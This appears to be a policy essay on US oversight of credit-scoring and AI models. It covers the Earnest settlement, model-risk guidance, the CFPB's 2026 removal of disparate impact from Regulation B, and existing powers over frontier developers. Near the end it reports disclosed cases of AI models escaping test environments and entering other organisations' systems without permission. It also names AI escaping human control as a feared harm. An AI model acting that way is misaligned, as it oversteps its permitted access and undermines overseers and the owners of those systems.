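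The last allegation concerned refusal notices. Employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted the educational factors in Earnest's models, so they picked another reason. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to give a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the loan, without being able to see how it produced its result. The federal circulars had already warned lenders about both problems, but in this case a public enforcer applied ECOA's notice rules to a named lender's scoring models.

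The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year, keep an inventory of the data and settings used for each, stop using school rank and the cohort default rate, and adopt methods to ensure that it underwrites with interpretable models. Earnest must also be able to validate each reason on every notice, which goes further than the CFPB's published instructions. After an initial review and report, it must send the state annual reports for three years, so the state's oversight could last until 2029.

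Massachusetts needed no new AI statute for this case. It relied on its general consumer protection act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and treated breaches of ECOA as breaches of that act. In *No AI Law?*, written for a law firm's clients, Metrey (2025) reads the case as proof that existing state law was enough. The case also took few staff. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator.

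### Quiet correction or no consequences

One explanation for the lack of federal cases is that regulators were correcting problems through supervision instead. Examiners could see the models, build alternatives and order changes in months, while a lawsuit would have taken years. The CFPB also had a legal reason for caution, because a lender facing a penalty could have argued in court that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. A ruling for the lender would have stopped every agency from using that theory. Lenders that heard about the examinations also had reason to change. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor advised them to build strong fair lending controls and thoroughly document their searches for alternatives.

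The alternative explanation is that lenders faced no real consequences. No applicant is publicly known to have received compensation, and no lender paid a penalty over a model. Competitors could learn from the examinations only what the CFPB chose to summarise. That January, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) complained that the CFPB had still not issued substantive guidance on methods and standards, more than three years after asking for comments. Both advocates and companies had requested guidance on when a lender should search for alternatives and how large a disparity should prompt a review.

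The evidence does not establish that supervision fixed the problems or that violations went unpunished. The CFPB reported new processes and draft policies but not smaller gaps or more accurate notices, and it did not say that the lenders had broken the law. The examinations did show that a federal agency could find weaknesses in complex credit models and build credible alternatives, which is better evidence of expertise and access than anything in the no-action letters.

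More enforcement would not necessarily have produced a precedent. Cross River and Earnest both settled without admitting anything. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, though its terms are public and other lenders can read what the enforcer demanded. Only a court ruling could have established how much accuracy every lender must give up for a fairer model, and no agency took that question to court over a machine-learning model in the cases described here.

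## How did bank supervisors apply their rules on model risk?

Supervisors directed individual banks to make changes and also gave all banks general guidance on managing their models. The Federal Reserve and OCC issued this guidance in 2011 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. It was not binding, but banks organised their work on models around it for fifteen years. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter text that leaves out generative AI.

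### One credit model under the 2011 guidance

Suppose a national bank, rather than an online lender, had built the model used to refuse the warehouse worker a loan. The 2011 guidance would cover it, because the guidance applies to any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, and this model turns several hundred facts about her into an estimate of 14 per cent.

The bank enters the model in a firm-wide inventory while developers are still working on it. The entry records the model's purpose and inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks. A manager who later wants to use the model for car loans can see in the inventory that the bank approved it only for personal loans.

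Developers have to show that their data suit the model's purpose, compare their method with alternatives and test the model on extreme values. If all 500,000 past loans in the data come from years of low unemployment, the developers should document that weakness so that the model's users know about it.

The bank then validates the model, generally using staff who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. They examine the design and the choice of variables, and check that a small change in one input does not cause a large change in the estimate. If they find serious faults, the bank should keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until the developers fix them. The two agencies called the principle behind this "effective challenge", and wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Even skilled validators lack influence if the lending business can ignore them.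 A record of models that the bank changed because of validation is one sign of influence.

Monitoring continues once the model is in use. The bank tracks how often loan officers override it, since frequent overrides suggest that it needs revision. It also back-tests, comparing predictions with what borrowers did. If the bank makes 10,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 5 per cent, it expects 500 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the standard deviation would be

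√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

so the total should fall between about 456 and 544 some 95 per cent of the time. With 610 defaults, the bank would have to find out whether the model omits an important factor. In a recession many borrowers default together, which makes the true range wider, and the bank has to justify the range it uses. Three-year loans also take three years to produce a full result, so the agencies advised banks to watch early signs as well, such as payments missed in the first few months.

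The steps in the 2011 guidance protect the bank more than the applicant. The guidance does not mention discrimination, and a model that predicts default accurately could pass every back-test while approving far fewer Black applicants than white ones. But a bank that followed the guidance would have a record of why it chose each variable, and the CFPB's examiners found that some car lenders had no such record.

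### Why banks followed guidance that did not bind them

In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve told GAO that such letters are not binding on institutions. GAO accepted that point in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) but concluded that SR 11-7 was still a rule under the act, because it could lead banks to change their internal operations and so had a substantial effect on them. The Federal Reserve should therefore have sent it to Congress in 2011.

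The guidance had most of its practical effect through examiners, who returned regularly and looked for the practices it described. A bank that disagreed with an examiner's interpretation had little reason to contest it, because producing another validation report was easier than disputing the point with its supervisor.

*If It Walks Like a Duck*, a critique by bank lawyers at the firm Hunton, accuses the banking agencies of issuing regulations "masquerading" as guidance, without the public comment or cost-benefit analysis that a rule requires. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the guidance led banks to spend heavily on validation, documentation and staffing, and that, according to industry feedback, supervisors applied it more prescriptively than intended, especially at small banks.

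For example, the 2011 text asks banks to review each model at least once a year, but the review can simply confirm that earlier validation still holds. Enough people thought this required full validation every year that the OCC corrected them in 2025. It told community banks that it had never required annual validation. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, it also said that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models.

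### Where machine learning strained the guidance

SR 11-7 calls for documentation that lets an outsider understand how a model operates, and for theory that published research generally supports. A bank can provide both for a scorecard. For a model made of several hundred decision trees, it can document the data, settings and test results, but it has no theory of why the software split borrowers at one income level and not another. Its validators have to rely partly on explanation tools, and Blattner and colleagues found that some of those were barely better than chance.

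Frequent retraining also complicates validation. The 2011 guidance calls for a bank to validate every redeveloped model before using it. At the pace of Upstart's updates, a lender would replace a model several times before borrowers finished repaying the three-year loans made with it, so the lender could fully back-test only models it had already retired.

Many banks buy their models. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should require its supplier to explain the model's design and provide test results, and should then check the model against its own loans. A small bank may have too few loans for that check to reveal much. If it has 300 loans and the model predicts a default rate of 5 per cent, it expects 15 defaults, but chance could easily produce anything from about 8 to 22. If the true rate were 7 per cent, the bank would typically see about 21 defaults and might well conclude that the model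 was working.

### The 2021 request for information

The agencies knew about these problems. In March 2021 the CFPB, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve, the NCUA and the OCC jointly asked the public how financial institutions used AI for fraud prevention, customer services and credit underwriting, according to Reg Report's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). They also asked about explainability, models that update themselves, suppliers and fair lending.

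The five agencies never issued joint guidance on AI in response. The OCC discussed AI in a handbook booklet on model risk later that year, and the bank regulators published general guidance on suppliers in 2023. Regulators relied on existing law and guidance instead. By 2025, four of them had told GAO that they would typically look at AI during broader examinations of safety, technology or compliance, according to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025).

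Applying the 2011 guidance to credit models was reasonable because it was general enough to cover them. But banks still had no agreed way to validate a model that nobody could fully explain.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC published the same text with its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

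| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks addressed | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex quantitative methods only, not simple arithmetic or rule-based software |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally staff who did not build or use the model | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisation |
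| Suppliers' models | The bank should require evidence and test results | The bank should understand the model, though the supplier may withhold code and data |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Orrick puts the earlier size threshold at $1 billion, a figure from the version of the guidance that the FDIC adopted in 2017. Smaller banks with unusually heavy exposure to model risk may still find the new guidance relevant.

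The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations from 2021, which the new text cites in a footnote, had already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. In the same footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who objects to a bank's model therefore has to show that the bank broke the law or engaged in such a practice, and cannot rely only on a missing document.

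Supervisors may now find it harder to criticize a bank formally, because the banking agencies have raised the threshold for doing so. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to reverse this change because it could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

The guidance still covers the model used to refuse the worker, because it applies to machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic. The new text is more useful than the old in one respect: it recognizes that validators of some models may find it more practical to use measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, than to evaluate the underlying theory. But it gives no level of error at which such a measure becomes unacceptable. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance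 on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, without replacing it with anything specific to credit scoring.

### What covers generative AI in a bank

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions such as moving money or changing records with limited human direction, from their rules on model risk because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, they wrote that a bank's own risk management practices should guide its controls on such tools.

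Other laws, including ECOA, still apply, and a supervisor could treat reckless use of a language model as an unsafe practice. But banks lost, or never had, an agreed description of good practice.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June the request was still only planned, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. It does not seem to have appeared since, so only its general topics are known.

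By June, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The Financial Express reported that regulators wanted to learn how banks used the technology and were not yet prescribing anything. By October, they were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

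The OCC was the first of the federal agencies to act, publishing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, on 4 November. The title is the administration's new name for AI in general and does not refer to a particular level of ability. The framework has sixteen components, such as permitted use, testing and internal audit, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions.

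The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of its failure and how freely it can act, not by how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. If a bank let an agent decide loan applications, an examiner could ask who set the limits on its powers, whether an employee reviewed refusals before they went out, and how the bank would shut it down.

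But these questions are not requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards or supervisory expectations for banks, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework is also only for OCC examiners. For state-chartered banks, the state supervisors' umbrella group had published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September, which *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes as optional for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks.

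### Prudence or a gap?

Supporters of the exclusion can point out that much of the 2011 guidance, including back-testing, assumes a model that produces a number, which a chatbot does not. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Detailed rules could also be obsolete within months. Another American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, considers definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but insists that banks still have to know their risks and who is accountable for them.

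The first of these articles supports removing a framework that does not fit, but objects to removing it without a replacement. SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with an owner and a validator. When several agents work on one process, each acts on the output of the one before, so an error can spread before anyone sees it. The article also cites GAO's 2019 decision as evidence that examiners will enforce guidance whatever its label, but GAO decided only that Congress should have received SR 11-7 for review.

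The timing strengthens the case that there is a gap. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC reported in the spring that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI "for material financial decisions", and warned that these systems were hard to explain and that methods for validating them were still developing. Banks thus had detailed advice on their more predictable models and almost none on those the OCC considered harder to check. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the agencies.

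Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

The exclusion was broader than the argument for it. Back-testing may not suit a language model, but an inventory, a named owner, limits on use and an independent reviewer do not depend on numerical output. In 2011 the agencies had written that methods outside their definition of a model should still be "subject to a rigorous control process". In 2026 they could have kept the controls that suit language models and set aside the statistical tests. The OCC's November framework partly does this by treating certain principles of model risk management as instructive for generative systems, but only one agency issued it, nearly seven months later.

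### Who can examine a bank's supplier?

Neither version of the guidance gives a supervisor power over the company that sells a bank its model. The three bank regulators get that power from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which covers certain services that outside companies perform for banks, including statistical and bookkeeping work. The CFPB can also examine companies that provide services to the lenders it supervises.

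The NCUA cannot examine credit unions' outside vendors, because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 covers banks and not credit unions. Congress gave it a temporary equivalent in 1998, ahead of expected computer failures in 2000, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. *NCUA Details Its AI Programs, Asks Congress for Third-Party Vendor Authority* (CU Times, 2022) reports that an NCUA official asked a House task force for the power again in May 2022. For now, the NCUA publishes resources to help credit unions vet AI suppliers themselves, but a credit union with a few dozen employees is unlikely to learn much from a company that declines to share its code.

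No bank regulator has publicly reported using its power over suppliers to examine the developer of a general-purpose AI model, though one may have done so, since such examinations are confidential. The nearest known case involved cloud computing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had inspected an Amazon facility in Virginia. The 1962 act covers the service that the bank receives, so an examiner could reasonably ask how an AI developer protects the bank's data and tells the bank about changes to the model. It is less clear that the examiner could demand to know how the developer trained a model that it sells to everyone.

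### A rule that Congress ordered

In home valuation, Congress told regulators to deal with a particular kind of model. Mortgage lenders often use automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price from records such as recent sales nearby. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required standards for these models that would ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest and require random testing. It also let regulators add other factors they considered appropriate.

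Six agencies, including the three bank regulators, the NCUA and the CFPB, issued the final rule in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. The agencies used their power to add factors and required lenders' controls to also ensure compliance with anti-discrimination law, which SR 11-7 does not mention.

The rule binds nonbank lenders as well as banks, and Congress named the FTC, the CFPB and state attorneys general to enforce it against companies without a federal bank or credit union supervisor. The agencies can't withdraw it with a bulletin, as they did SR 11-7. They would have to go through notice and comment again, and the instruction from Congress would remain even after a repeal.

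But the rule took the agencies fourteen years to issue, and it is no more precise than the guidance. It sets no maximum valuation error or acceptable gap between neighbourhoods, and leaves each lender to design its own controls. It also covers only valuations of a borrower's main home, so it does not apply to the warehouse worker's application for an unsecured loan.

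## How much of the record survived a change of government?

Donald Trump returned to office three days after the CFPB published its account of the model examinations. Over the next eighteen months, federal agencies withdrew their main guidance on credit models and removed disparate impact from the federal rules on credit. Lenders still had to give refused applicants specific reasons.

### From an executive order to a regulation

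On 23 April 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes and regulations that include it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). An executive order can't amend a statute or a regulation, so an applicant could still sue a lender over disparate impact the next day. Examinations were easier to change, and the CFPB closed the parts of its open examinations that relied on disparate impact.

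The CFPB then withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, through a single Federal Register notice that took effect the same day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) counts 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other items. Some dated from 2011 and others from Trump's first term. The withdrawn documents included Circular 2022-03, on credit refusals made with complex models. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page also lists a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring.

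The CFPB had begun reviewing its guidance only that April. It considered leaving the documents in force during the review but decided against it because it was reducing enforcement, and so had "no pressing need" for guidance, and because other federal and state regulators did overlapping work (CFPB, 2025). A government summary, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, found no criticism of any specific interpretation in the notice and treats the withdrawal as a pause in using the documents (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal on 12 May did not change Regulation B, so a lender that could not identify accurate reasons for its refusals was still violating it.

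Three days after the mass withdrawal, the CFPB separately rescinded a 2022 interpretive rule on the states' power to enforce the federal law that created the agency, although it had just cited state regulators as a reason for doing less itself. Mondaq's *CFPB Narrows State Enforcement Powers By Rescinding 2022 Interpretative Rule* reports that the agency now considered the 2022 reading of that power too broad.

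The OCC needed only a bulletin, issued in July 2025, to delete references to disparate impact from its fair lending examination handbook and tell examiners to stop looking for it. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the removal of such references among the steps that led up to the change in Regulation B.

That change took much longer. The CFPB proposed it on 13 November 2025 and accepted comments for about a month. It received about 64,500, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule as proposed and published it on 22 April 2026, almost a year after the executive order. The bank regulators had replaced their guidance on model risk five days earlier. The rule took effect on 21 July.

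### What the new rule means for a credit model

Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces that sentence with a statement that the act does not provide for one. The agency also deleted the official interpretation under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if a less harmful one would meet the lender's need "as well". Upstart and its monitor had disagreed over how to apply that standard. Federal examiners who follow the new rule no longer have to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

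The new interpretation still bars lenders from using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race, but only when someone designed or applied that factor "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A machine-learning model can find a proxy that nobody intended. In the earlier example of a magazine read by only one ethnic group, a lender could argue that the ban no longer applies because its software picked out the subscription by itself.

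Opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact matters especially for automated models, because intent is hard to prove. The agency replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and users and so hinder models that widen access to credit. However, it described the outcome as "a choice of Congress" and did not base its decision on that prediction.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own models, since other laws may require such checks. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also wrote that disparate-impact liability encourages lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A compliance officer could reasonably conclude that searching for a fairer model now carries legal risk.

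The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and barred for-profit lenders from reserving special credit programmes for people of a particular race, colour, national origin or sex. In June 2026 it rescinded its older guidance on how to run such programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects lenders to save money but has no data to estimate how much. The Bureau also acknowledged that some consumers might have less legal protection or find credit harder to get.

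### One best meaning

The CFPB had to defend its new reading under a legal standard that was less than two years old. Until June 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so an agency could replace one reasonable reading with another when the government changed, as long as it gave reasons. That month, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The court wrote that statutes have "a single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacts them.

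The CFPB therefore argued that its reading was the best one. In 2015 the Supreme Court had held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, largely because the act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race refers to consequences. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and has no similar language. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 regulation, had relied entirely on congressional committee reports, one of which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

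Opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in Griggs v. Duke Power, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress wrote ECOA. They added that the 2015 decision applied the doctrine to the Fair Housing Act's lending provisions, which also don't mention effects. The CFPB responded that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would make no sense unless those provisions covered disparate impact, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

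Opponents also pointed out that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB said the provision could refer to degrees of intent. A lender can also break the rules on refusal notices by accident, so the provision would have a purpose even if ECOA did not cover disparate impact.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding. The agency is right that those decisions contain little analysis of the act's text. Its argument is weakest on the lending part of the Fair Housing Act, where the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact even though that part lacks the kind of wording the CFPB says is crucial.

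Loper Bright makes such a reversal harder to defend, but it would also make it harder to restore the effects test later. A future CFPB could write the test back into Regulation B, but judges would owe that reading no deference either. If the Supreme Court ruled on the question, only Congress could change the answer.

Agencies have more freedom where Congress has expressly given them discretion. ECOA lets the CFPB make adjustments it judges necessary to carry out the act. A federal appeals court relied on that provision in 2024 to uphold the ban on discouraging applicants, and the CFPB used the same provision in 2026 to narrow the ban.

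### Two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the rule in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that had monitored Upstart. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) summarises the complaint. The alliance argues that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB analysed costs inadequately and skipped a required panel on small businesses, and that the acting director had no authority to issue it. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

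On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. Their lawyers come from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the Upstart monitorship. The suit challenges the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special credit programmes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court was reported to have ruled by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force. Because the cases are in two regions, appeals courts could disagree, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

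NCLC suggests that the litigation may restrain lenders while they wait for a decision. But ECOA gives them less reason for caution, because it shields a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. If the plaintiffs win in 2027, lenders will probably not be liable under ECOA for the disparate impact of models they used in the meantime.

### Money and staff

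Congress funded the CFPB through the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, partly to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 a new Congress cut the agency's maximum annual funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. That lowered the limit from about $823 million to about $446 million. The agency had spent $755 million in the year to September 2024. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" from which to fund the CFPB. A federal judge rejected the argument at the end of December.

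The dispute over staff also went to court. The CFPB had 1,758 employees in September 2024, and the administration at first tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the bureau's workforce. A district judge blocked mass dismissals in March 2025. A year later the Justice Department submitted a plan to cut about two-thirds, and on 19 June 2026 an appeals court refused to allow it. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that the judges sent the case back to the district court without the 45-day deadline the government wanted.

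Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, also puts the planned cut at nearly two-thirds, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes it as about half of the remaining workforce. Both figures can be right if the workforce had already fallen from 1,758 to just under 1,200, since cutting two-thirds of the first number or half of the second would leave just under 600 people.

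The courts could stop the dismissals but did not decide what the remaining employees would work on. In May 2026 the CFPB said it would move all staff to its Washington headquarters, which Reuters considered likely to cause resignations. A future director could reissue Circular 2022-03 in a day but would need much longer to recruit people who can rebuild and test a lender's model.

### What the warehouse worker still has

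ECOA still entitles the worker to specific reasons for her refusal, and the CFPB did not change Regulation B's section on notices. The lender must still keep records of her application. She can sue on her own behalf for up to five years after a violation, and a court can award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages in addition to any actual loss. If her letter says only that she scored too low, the letter is evidence of a violation. If it gives four specific but wrong reasons, she has little chance of finding out, because only the lender has the model.

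The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages and other loans secured by a home. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the 2015 Supreme Court decision rests on the statute and would survive the repeal. The act does not cover the worker's unsecured loan, though it would apply if she owned a home and borrowed the same $10,000 against it.

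For other kinds of credit, the main protection against disparate impact is now state law. NCLC lists credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, but not all of them cover disparate impact, so the worker's protection depends on where she lives. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that the state's law may cover it. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. Less than three months after the executive order, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included disparate impact.

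State rules face challenges as well. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact. It argues that lenders could comply only by considering race in their decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If courts accepted that argument, opponents could use it against similar rules in other states. A trade association also gains less from a weaker federal rule if its members must still test their models for the states. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders would have to keep testing.

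### Would a statute have lasted?

The table compares what it took to undo each protection with what it would take to bring it back.

| Protection | How the government undid it | What restoring it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Federal examinations for disparate impact | Executive order and instructions to examiners | New instructions and trained staff |
| Circular 2022-03 | One notice, effective the same day | Another notice |
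| Effects test in Regulation B | Proposal, comments and final rule, 250 days from proposal to effect | The same procedure, or a court ruling |
| CFPB's former funding limit | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Duty to give reasons | Still in force | |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Still in force | |

Guidance fell fastest because an agency that issues it without public comment can withdraw it the same way. Withdrawal is also hard to challenge, since Circular 2022-03 bound no lender and an applicant would struggle to show that she lost a legal right when the CFPB withdrew it. To change Regulation B, the CFPB had to publish its reasoning, answer objections and wait, and that procedure gave the National Fair Housing Alliance several grounds for its lawsuit.

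This pattern provides some evidence, though less than the table implies, that Congress could have protected the rules on credit models by writing them into a statute. The administration set out to eliminate disparate impact but showed no comparable hostility to refusal notices, so the duty to give reasons may have survived because nobody tried to remove it. The funding limit was also in a statute, but it lasted only until a new majority in Congress changed it.

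The disparate-impact test is more informative. Congress has not repealed ECOA's ban on discrimination, but the CFPB now reads the ban more narrowly than it did for its first fourteen years and has removed the test by rule. It could do so because the test depended on committee reports and a regulation. If Congress had written the test into the act, as it later did for employment, the CFPB could not have removed it that way.

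The CFPB could still have stopped looking for violations. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A statute is therefore more likely to remain effective when people outside the federal executive can enforce it too. Applicants and states can enforce ECOA, but neither has an examiner's routine access to a lender's model.

### Overreach or accountability?

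Supporters of the reversals say they correct a mistake, because the CFPB had built demanding requirements on disparate impact, a doctrine that Congress never wrote into ECOA. Industry commenters cited the bureau's allegations against car lenders. They also complained that it had pressed mortgage companies to open branches and lend more to particular groups, remedies that the act does not mention. Credit unions said that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently. Congress had sided with such critics in 2018, when it used the Congressional Review Act to overturn the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending.

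The history of the model examinations supports part of this criticism. Examiners expected lenders to search for fairer models before the CFPB stated this in an official document, and the CFPB never said how much loss of accuracy was acceptable. The public had more opportunity to comment on the repeal than on that expectation.

Supporters can also defend the reversals as democratic, since voters elected a new president and officials he can dismiss changed the policy. The number of hostile comments does not refute this, because a comment period is not a vote. The argument works well for the executive order and the choice of enforcement priorities. It works less well for the Regulation B rule, because the CFPB did not present the rule as a choice made on behalf of voters. It told its critics that "policy cannot override the law". If ECOA has one meaning, fixed by Congress in the 1970s, an election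 cannot change it, and the rule's validity depends on whether the agency read the act correctly.

The charge of overreach also does not explain why the CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03. The CFPB did not object to the circular's position on refusals by complex models, and lenders had been asking for more guidance on how to explain such decisions. Lenders must still explain them, but now have less guidance on how to do so.

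## Do existing powers reach the developers of frontier models?

Nearly every duty in the lending record fell on a lender. ECOA binds the company that refuses the warehouse worker's loan, and regulators could identify that company and often inspect it. No agency supervises the developer of a frontier model the way the OCC supervises a national bank, and the developer may sell the same model to the worker's lender, to a hospital and to someone who wants to hack both.

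### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Existing law covers much of what people do with frontier models. A bank that used one to refuse the worker credit would have to give her specific reasons, just as a bank using a scorecard would. A criminal who used one to break into the bank's computers would commit a long-standing federal offence, and in its June 2026 order on frontier models the White House told the attorney general to prioritise such cases. Some methods of supervision can also be applied to frontier models. CFPB examiners tested lenders' models without waiting for an applicant to complain, and government evaluators can test a frontier model before its public release.

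But these laws mostly bind the people who use a model, while only the developer can retrain it, add safeguards or delay its release. A criminal might use a frontier model to find a flaw in the bank's software and empty the worker's account. She has never dealt with the developer, and the bank may not have either, in which case the bank's supervisor has no reason to inspect the developer.

The harms also differ in how often they happen. A supervisor can compare a model's predictions with the outcomes of a bank's 10,000 loans. The harms that people fear most from frontier models, such as a crippling cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or a system that escapes human control, may be very rare and very large. Suppose the true chance of such a disaster is 1 per cent a year. The chance of ten years without one would be about 90 per cent (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). If the annual chance were 0.1 per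 cent, the chance of ten quiet years would be about 99 per cent. A regulator who had seen ten quiet years could hardly tell the two cases apart. They would need about 300 quiet years to be 95 per cent confident that the annual chance was below 1 per cent.

A regulator of frontier models therefore has to act on tests of what a model can do, and on near misses. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. A regulator can count such incidents only if it hears about them. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI argues that voluntary reports from companies have proven insufficient and that reporting should be mandatory.

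### What the statutes allow

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published by the same institute in 2024, examined whether the government's existing powers could support a full system of oversight. Under such a system, the government would track and license the hardware for training frontier models, the training itself, and the release of the finished models.

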